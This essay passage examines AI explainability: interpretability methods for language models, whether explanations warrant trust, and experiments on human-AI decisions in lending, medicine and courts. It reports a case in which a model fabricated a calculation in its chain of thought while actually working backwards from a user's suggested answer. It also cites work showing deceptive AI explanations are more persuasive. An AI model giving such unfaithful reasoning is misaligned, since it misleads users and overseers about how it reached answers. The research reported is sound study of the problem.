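*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph of the model's internal features, those for pregnancy and blood pressure fed most strongly into a group for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy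 that the prompt never named. That group then activated features for other signs of preeclampsia, including problems with vision. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were active at the same time.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This experiment is much better evidence than a rationale because the researchers changed the supposed cause inside the model and observed the effect.

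The method can also expose a misleading chain of thought. In another test, the model was asked to multiply a cosine it couldn't calculate by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

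The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but checking it takes more time. At that rate, a bank that refused 1,000 people a month might get useful graphs for 250 of them, and understanding those graphs would take 250 to 500 hours before any checking. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the published examples use prompts of a few lines and a loan file may run to many pages.

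Some of the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues publish leave the main question open. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a complete account would be readable. Their most consistent finding was that the mechanisms are complex even for simple prompts, and they think a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph. This fits Suzuki and Wang's theorem that a completely faithful explanation of a capable model may have to be very long. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method would quite probably miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that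 a model is safe. Similarly, a bank that looks for discrimination in its model and finds none has only weak evidence that there is none.

### Words the model is ready to produce

A newer method from Anthropic gives up on tracing every step and looks only for concepts that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measure how small changes in h at one layer affect the final layer, and average the results over 1,000 prompts:

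J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)]

They multiply the model's current state, h, by J and convert the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that this state generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one text.

For example, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

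These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, and some tasks don't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model was still using the passage's language, but through internal activity that the swap didn't change.

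Similarly, if "debts" ranked highly while a model assessed a loan application, that would suggest that the concept was available to the model, but the ranked list wouldn't show whether debts counted for or against the applicant, or by how much. Ethnicity could still have influenced the result even if no word connected with it appeared in the list. The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which excludes many longer words and phrases.

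Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, so a bank that sends applications to a company's model over the internet can't use either. The bank could use the lens on a model whose weights are public, and readings for some of these models are already online.

### What the bank and the doctor can be told

Suppose a language model recommends refusing our applicant and writes that her debts are too high. As with any other black box, the loan officer can check this by changing the file and running the model again. The model's answers vary, so each version of the file needs several runs. If the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with debts at 45% of her income, but in only 2 of 20 with debts at 37%, debts clearly matter in her case. The bank can test the effect of her postcode in the same way.

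Without such runs, nobody can assure the officer that the applicant's debts determined the decision, or that something missing from the model's rationale had no effect. The model's developer usually couldn't either. A bank that copies the rationale into a refusal letter takes a legal risk, because the CJEU's ruling and Regulation B both require an accurate account.

A bank could avoid much of this problem by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income and debts from payslips and bank statements, and letting a scorecard make the decision. The reasons in the letter would exactly match how the scorecard made the decision, and the applicant could check both figures against her own records. The bank would lose whatever else the model might have learned from the documents, such as why she changed jobs.

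A doctor can use a model's rationale without believing that it describes the model's computation. If the model suggests preeclampsia and cites the patient's blood pressure and stage of pregnancy, the doctor can check both facts and judge whether they support the diagnosis. She can also order a test for protein in the urine. She can't learn from the rationale which facts the model failed to take into account, or whether different wording in the patient's notes would have led to another diagnosis. To test the effect of wording, she could reword the notes and run the model again.

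## Why explanations raise confidence, and when it is warranted

A language model can write a plausible reason for nearly any answer, including a wrong one. A loan officer who reads that reason may feel surer of the model's recommendation. DARPA, the US defence agency that ran the explainable AI programme, wanted users to trust AI systems "appropriately", which must include trusting them less when they are wrong.

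### Trust, reliance and warranted confidence

Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I trust this system". They measure reliance, which is behaviour, by recording whether people follow the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that one can occur without the other. For example, a loan officer may distrust a model but follow its advice because the bank requires it.

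Neither measure shows whether the confidence is deserved. If a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, an officer who always follows it will also be right in 90, but will miss all ten of its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis therefore use "appropriate reliance" to mean telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Their search for experiments that measured this objectively returned 729 results, of which 22 met their criteria.

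A person's confidence in a system is warranted if it is higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. For example, two officers might rate their confidence in a model's advice from 1 to 5 in each case.

| | Average when the model is right | Average when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Second officer | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The first officer is more confident overall, but only the second has any warning of a mistake. An explanation that raised both of the second officer's averages by half a point would increase trust without making mistakes easier to spot.

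### How closely explanations and trust go together

Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis of 90 studies found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). If both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people whose system is more explainable than average would also have above-average trust, compared with 44 of every 100 people whose system is less explainable than average.

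Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer science publications from 2017 to 2024 that had both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,305 records and kept the 90 that reported the statistics they needed and used sound methods. The search could easily have missed studies that used only a related word such as "interpretability" or "transparency".

The 90 studies differ a great deal. Thirty used methods such as SHAP and LIME, while 25 used models that people can read. Sixty measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis calculate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results is more than chance would produce. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. Explanations might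 therefore have almost no connection with trust in one hospital and a fairly strong one in another. (Elsewhere in the paper, the correlation is 0.194, and Atf and Lewis call it "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. "Weak" is the better description.)

A correlation also doesn't show that explanations cause trust. People who already like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly. In one study that Atf and Lewis describe, people in Vienna helped create an online tool that calculated their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed account of the calculation but trusted the tool mostly because they believed that researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had built it.

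Even if explanations strongly increased trust, that wouldn't necessarily be good. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people what they need to decide for themselves. Their definition of trust covers both. They also quote Rudin and her colleagues, who hold that readable models can create distrust as well as trust. For example, after seeing Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations of the wolf classifier, most of the students who had trusted it no longer did. Those explanations worked as intended, but a result like that would lower the correlation between explainability and trust.

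### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations might raise trust. According to *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025), explanations can help users understand an AI system as if it had beliefs and goals, and can give the user and the system a shared understanding of the task. Both make the system's behaviour less surprising. For example, a loan officer who learns that the bank's model refuses anyone with debts above 40% of income can predict that it will refuse the next such applicant.

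This gives the officer good reason to be confident about what the model will do, but not about whether it will be right. The rule may refuse many people who would have repaid. Predictability is more useful to someone who also knows how the system goes wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, its owner can subtract two kilos, but only after comparing it with a more accurate scale.

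In the flat-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who were best at guessing the model's predictions were worse than others at correcting its price for the flat with three bathrooms. They apparently didn't consider whether the price made sense for that flat.

### Checking the reasons

Explanations may also raise trust because they let people judge the system's reasoning. An officer who sees that the model counted a debt the applicant has already repaid can discount the refusal. If every figure is right and the reasons make sense, the officer has some reason to be more confident. This is easier to defend than predictability because a bad explanation can also lower confidence.

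It depends on the officer having time and relevant knowledge, and on the explanation including what influenced the recommendation. If a language model's rationale is unfaithful, the officer can check every statement in it, find nothing wrong, and become more confident in a recommendation the model made for a different reason.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) uses "exoplanations" for the accounts that language models give of their own outputs. The paper warns that a bold account of an invented statement can give people false confidence in the statement, and that people may accept the account without examining the evidence. If they later discover that these accounts don't describe how the model behaves, they may stop trusting the system even where it deserves trust. The paper therefore considers it a "dark pattern" (an interface design that misleads users) to present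 such accounts as real explanations.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* also questions the usual assumption that people come to trust a system because they understand it. It argues that people may also need trust because explanation is difficult. An officer with 40 files to finish by the evening can't check every reason, so they have to take most explanations on trust. The explanation is then one more thing to trust rather than a way to find out whether the model is right.

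### Feeling fairly treated

People affected by a decision may care as much about how an institution treated them as about whether its model was accurate. According to UCD Smurfit School's 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

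| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. This is a large gain, but it only moved people from distrust to roughly neutral, near the midpoint of 4. Emotional confidence stayed below the midpoint, and people were still inclined to appeal. They were imagining the decision, and someone who has actually lost custody of a child or a claim for compensation may be harder to reassure.

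The researchers think explanations raised trust by making the process seem fairer. Respect was the strongest factor, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, suggests that an explanation shows people the court takes their need to understand seriously.

Respect may not be the main factor in every comparison. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges mainly because of beliefs about how accurate and thorough human judges are. This is compatible with the finding about respect, which concerns what an explanation adds rather than what a human judge adds. But a court that explained its AI courteously might still seem unfair to people who thought the AI was careless.

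The press release presents the lower intention to appeal as a sign that explanations can strengthen trust in the process. Fewer appeals are a benefit if the decisions were sound, because people save themselves money and worry and the court has more time for other cases, but if the decisions were wrong, the mistakes go uncorrected.

The table compares a court that explains nothing with two courts that give different kinds of explanation. In this hypothetical example, each court makes 1,000 unfavourable decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong decision.

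| | Appeals against the 900 correct decisions | Appeals against the 100 wrong decisions | Wrong decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 40 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 405 | 45 | 55 |
| Explanation that helps people recognise mistakes | 315 | 80 | 20 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, from 600 to 450 and 395 respectively. But the reassuring one leaves 15 more mistakes in place than no explanation, while the informative one leaves 20 fewer. Researchers can't tell the two apart by measuring the average intention to appeal. They would have to vary whether the imagined decision was correct and see whether explanations discouraged appeals equally in both cases. Some hold that people are owed reasons so that they can contest a decision. On that view, an explanation fails in its purpose if it makes people who were wronged less likely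 to appeal.

### Reasons with nothing in them

Explanations may raise confidence simply because almost anything that sounds like a reason reassures people. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues studied 120 people about to use a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first to copy five pages, 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. With "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. Empty explanations like this are called placebic, after placebo pills.

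*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) retells Langer's study and tests the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. The researchers asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details to calculate her needs.

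Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine with placebic explanations and all ten with real ones. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, but only six in the group with real explanations did.

The explanations may also have changed behaviour. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. However, one of the placebic messages said the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This gives no real reason, but the promise of a better diet may have persuaded some people by itself. Each group had ten people, all with a background in information technology, so Eiband and colleagues treat the results only as a reason for larger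 studies.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment with 189 people recruited online. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming their US state pension to receive the most money over their lives. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group got no explanations, a second got placebic ones that added no information, and a third got useful ones that reflected how the pension calculator worked. Everyone then solved ten new cases without help.

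People who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors in the test than people who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Placebic explanations were no better than none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain. It was statistically significant for the bonus payments people earned (p = 0.036) but not for the size of their errors (p = 0.073). People rated useful and placebic explanations as equally satisfying, so a company that asked users only whether they liked its explanations could not have told which kind it was giving them.

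Empty explanations don't always work. Shymanski and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with mixed results:

- In one, placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often than no explanation did.
- In another, they raised trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.
- In a third, people who saw meaningful heat maps had significantly different levels of confidence from people who saw meaningless ones.

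In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions.

By contrast, *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system on a task where they could hardly judge its answers. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations reported significantly more trust than those who saw only the system's prediction. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

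These results may reflect that people look harder at a reason when they have their own opinion or something to lose. Most people have views about songs, but few can check an unfamiliar prediction. Langer's team similarly proposed that people consider an explanation's content only if something prompts them to. This interpretation is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, empty reasons would be most persuasive to the people least able to notice mistakes, such as loan applicants who know nothing about lending.

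### The illusion of understanding

An explanation can also make people overestimate how much they know. Most people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it step by step, and then they rate their understanding lower. Psychologists call this overestimation the "illusion of explanatory depth".

Shymanski and colleagues report that Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI. People who saw explanations of single decisions overestimated how well they understood the whole model, which those explanations weren't enough to explain. This was especially true of people without expertise in the subject. Participants rated their own understanding lower after a test of how well they knew the model.

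After reading 20 refusals that all mention high debts, a loan officer may feel familiar with the model but have no idea whether it would accept someone with debts at 38% of income and only six months in a job. Asking the officer to predict a few such cases before relying on the model would reveal this gap and take little time.

### An answer first, then an explanation

Most experiments show people the AI's answer and its explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In the first study, 27 master's students each solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight pictures that followed a pattern, and the student chose the missing ninth from eight options. Students earned money for every correct answer.

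Each student chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They could change their answer and rating after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. In half of the study, the explanation was text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other half, the answer came from a different neural network and the explanation was a heat map.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
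|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any AI output | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = 0.010). The explanation did not make them more accurate or help them notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from about 65% to 62%, which could easily be chance.

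The students' added confidence may have been warranted, since they also ended the study more accurate than they began. Perhaps they needed the explanation to recognize an improvement that the AI's answer had already brought. The averages can't rule this out, because they don't show whether confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones. If it rose equally on both, the students learned nothing about which answers to doubt.

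The study also had no group that took a second look at the AI's answer without an explanation, so the extra time alone may have made people surer. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones, and a placebic group here would have shown whether the content of the explanations mattered. Cohen and colleagues didn't calculate in advance how many people they needed, and they advise caution about results that show no effect. The puzzles may also be unusually hard to explain in words, since written explanations did raise accuracy in one of their two later studies, which used verbal logic questions.

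Students' initial confidence also affected how much they relied on the AI. When their first answer differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and the most confident 36% of the time. So an explanation that makes someone surer of a wrong answer may also make them less willing to listen to a correction.

### When the added confidence is warranted

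The condition for warranted confidence can be stated exactly. Let p be the share of cases in which the system is right. Let a be the chance that a person finds its explanation convincing when it is right, and b the chance that the person finds it convincing when it is wrong. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the system is right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

This is higher than p only if a is greater than b. The table shows three possibilities for a system that is right 80% of the time.

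| Explanation | Convincing when right | Convincing when wrong | Chance the system is right after a convincing explanation | After an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Informative | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Most persuasive when wrong | 90% | 95% | 79% | 89% |

An empty explanation leaves the chance that the decision is correct at 80%, however much it reassures people. An informative explanation justifies raising that chance to 92% if the reasons look good, and lowering it by much more if they look bad. An explanation that never looks bad can't justify any increase, because it would look good even if the decision were wrong.

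A person can also trust a good system too little. If an officer thinks a model is right 60% of the time but it is right 90% of the time, an empty explanation that raises the officer's estimate will bring it closer to the truth. But this would be luck, since the same explanation would raise the estimate just as much for a model that was right 40% of the time. The officer's added confidence should come from the model's test results, which the bank could simply provide.

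Even an unfaithful explanation can lead to warranted confidence in a single answer, as when a doctor confirms a suggested diagnosis of preeclampsia with a urine test. But the doctor has learned little about how the model will diagnose the next patient. The explanation must also be faithful to justify confidence in the model's reasoning.

Confidence that a process is fair needs a different kind of support. When a court respectfully tells people that a judge reviewed the AI's recommendation, their trust in the process is warranted only if the judge did review it and could have rejected it. The AI's accuracy and the court's respectful tone don't establish either condition.

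A bank can estimate a and b before it gives explanations to its officers. It could take 200 past loans with known outcomes, 100 that the model predicted correctly and 100 that it got wrong, and ask officers who don't know the outcomes whether each explanation convinces them. If they accept 90 of the explanations for correct predictions and 85 of those for wrong ones, and the model is 80% accurate overall, a convincing explanation raises the chance that a prediction is right to only about 81%. Officers who felt much surer than that would be overconfident.

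## Whether explanations improve human decisions

A loan officer who trusts a model more doesn't necessarily make better decisions. People who expect explanations to improve decisions usually reason as follows:

1. The officer has to accept or override the model's advice on each application.
2. A bare answer, such as "refuse", gives the officer no grounds for choosing between the two in this case.
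3. An explanation gives grounds that the officer can check.
4. So officers who receive explanations make better decisions.

The argument also assumes that the officer will check the reasons and act on what they find. The first premise holds wherever a person makes the final decision, although the officer can ignore the advice and assess the application from scratch. The rest depends on how people behave, which experiments can test.

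### Agreement and recovery

An explanation can help people follow an AI more often when it is right, or correct it more often when it is wrong. The accuracy of a person working with an AI is

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of cases the AI gets right. Agreement, a, is how often the person gives the AI's answer when that answer is right. Recovery, r, is how often the person reaches the correct answer when the AI is wrong. An officer who always follows the AI has a = 1 and r = 0, and so is as accurate as the AI. To be more accurate, the officer must correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting correct answers.

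In Cohen and colleagues' staged study, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. The researchers then measured agreement and recovery in two further experiments. In one, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In the other, 100 people each solved ten visual puzzles. In both, the AI was right on 60% of the questions, and each group of 20 people received a different kind of support.

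| Task and support | Agreement | Recovery | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Puzzles, explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

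For the logic questions with a language model's explanations, the formula gives

0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 0.725

This result supports the argument most strongly. These people were 24 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer, and 12.5 points more accurate than the AI alone. About 16 of the 24 points came from following correct advice more often, and 8 from correcting more of the AI's mistakes. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

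The groups were small. Everyone in the logic experiment had help from the AI, so the results don't show how well people would have done alone. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Separate statistical evidence supports the gain in accuracy, but it is less certain that recovery improved.

On the visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations scored 57%, while people without any AI scored 24.6% and the AI itself scored 60%. No kind of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. People who read explanations followed most of the correct advice but recovered from only about one mistake in six. The task may not be the only reason that results differed between the logic questions and the puzzles, because ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote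 those for the puzzles.

### More accurate without being more discerning

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate even if they don't help anyone tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. An AI gave advice based on each car's photographs and technical details, and was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

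Explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. With explanations, people agreed with correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They recovered from wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, but that drop could be due to chance. People apparently followed the AI more often whether or not it was right, which improved accuracy because the AI was usually right.

Some participants saw explanations and the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details, as well as its overall advice. They accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only the overall advice (77.4% against 67.8%), but reached the right answer less often when the advice was wrong (35.4% against 43.8%). Their overall accuracy was 66.9%, against 61.8%, while accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved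 in the same way, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%.

Seeing the separate conclusions had almost no effect unless they matched. When they did, people followed correct advice more often (80.0% against 70.8%) but recovered from fewer mistakes (25.0% against 37.5%). A match was no reason to trust the AI more, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not its two conclusions matched. Both conclusions came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

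### Experiments with and without feedback

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between results.

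Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so people weren't told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis included any groups with feedback.

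The reanalysis used Hedges' g, which here measures, in standard deviations, the gap between how the person and AI performed together and how the better of the two performed alone. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, g = −0.31 means the person and AI together scored about three points lower than the better of the two alone.

| Experiments with explanations | Results | g | 95% interval |
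|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In the first row, g compares the human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone, not with people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations made anyone less accurate. The second row is encouraging, but its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 results. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so people who got it may have done better for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked several such possibilities and found the same pattern, but they call their conclusions tentative.

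*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Half of its 320 participants predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether students would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction and received feedback after every case. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

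Explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44). People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions (p = 0.03), and much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of people in each of these groups outperformed the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two groups given persuasive explanations, though these differences could be due to chance.

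These results also count against the second premise. People who saw the AI's predictions without explanations still followed the correct ones more often than the wrong ones. They had a description of the person each prediction was about and could notice when the prediction didn't fit it. With explanations, people became less discerning, although Marusich and colleagues found this in an analysis they hadn't planned.

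Their experiment shows that adding feedback isn't always enough to make explanations useful. It doesn't refute the idea that feedback helps, since it had no group without feedback. Participants had only 26 cases to learn from, six of them for practice, and a short list of facts about a student often can't determine whether the student will pass. Berger and colleagues themselves expect little learning where feedback is noisy or late.

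Learning from experience is particularly hard in lending because a borrower may take years to default. The bank also never finds out whether most of the people it refused would have repaid, so an officer who wrongly follows the model's advice to refuse someone may never learn of the mistake.

### Reasons that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

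An explanation like this can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that has to choose among 1,000 labels for a photograph and is right only 10% of the time. If its explanations let people recognise every correct answer, agreement is 100%. Someone who can label 80% of photographs correctly without help would then score

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

An explanation's usefulness depends on whether it lets the reader check the AI's answer without redoing the task, not on its form. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says so. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the rest of the review may still be negative. The reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

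Fok and Weld's survey of 29 tasks from earlier experiments fits this account well. In the five tasks where they judged the explanations checkable, people with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone. The same was true in three other tasks, but there, showing the AI's answer and confidence was enough without an explanation. In the remaining 21, people with the AI did not do better than both. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results had come out, and knowing the results could have influenced their judgments.

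Their survey lists explanations for a logical reasoning task as not checkable, but this case is hard to classify. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that earlier experiment, and people scored only 55.5% with them, compared with 72.5% with a language model's explanations on the same kind of question. So whether people can check an answer may depend as much on how the explanation is written as on the task.

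Explanations can also reveal that an AI has made a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld think such cases are too rare to help much. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which reassures people. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, and someone who rejects the reason may then reject the answer too. A person who spots a bad reason still has to work out the correct answer.

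This is a serious problem for the third premise when the AI predicts the future. If the bank explains that the applicant's debts equal 45% of her income, the officer can check the figure against her bank statements. That may uncover an error in her file, but it can't show whether she would repay. Borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes, so Fok and Weld object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. They would ask whether the officer relied on the judgment, their own or the AI's, that was more likely to be right given what was known at the time.

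The same view explains why even an unfaithful explanation can help with a single decision. For example, a route drawn through a maze proves that a way out exists, regardless of how the AI found it.

### The cost of checking

People don't always check an AI's answer, even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. On this view, people overrely on AI, meaning they accept its wrong answers, partly because they choose to save effort. An explanation reduces overreliance only if checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task.

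Across five studies, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to what people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve alone, seeing the route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions and seemed to improve their accuracy.

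The other studies varied the effort and the reward. A highlighted route reduced overreliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

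Vasconcelos and colleagues show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they tested this under favourable conditions. Participants solved mazes, and the researchers made sure that the route shown for every wrong suggestion passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. The explanation for a wrong loan refusal or diagnosis may not contain a visible error.

Their account also predicts when a busy officer will skip the explanation. Suppose a model is wrong about one application in ten, and each mistake the officer lets through causes an hour of extra work later. Checking every explanation saves at most six minutes per application on average. If each check takes ten minutes, an officer who cares only about time will accept the advice unchecked. The applicant, who may lose the loan, would care more about catching mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to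 Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also lists lack of time among the causes of overreliance, along with organisations that treat an AI as an authority.

People can take longer to do a task with an AI's explanation than without AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Without AI, each judgment took about seven seconds. With GPT-4's answer and its written reasoning, it took tutors about ten seconds and the others about twelve. Neither written reasoning nor highlighted words significantly improved accuracy, and written reasoning increased overreliance.

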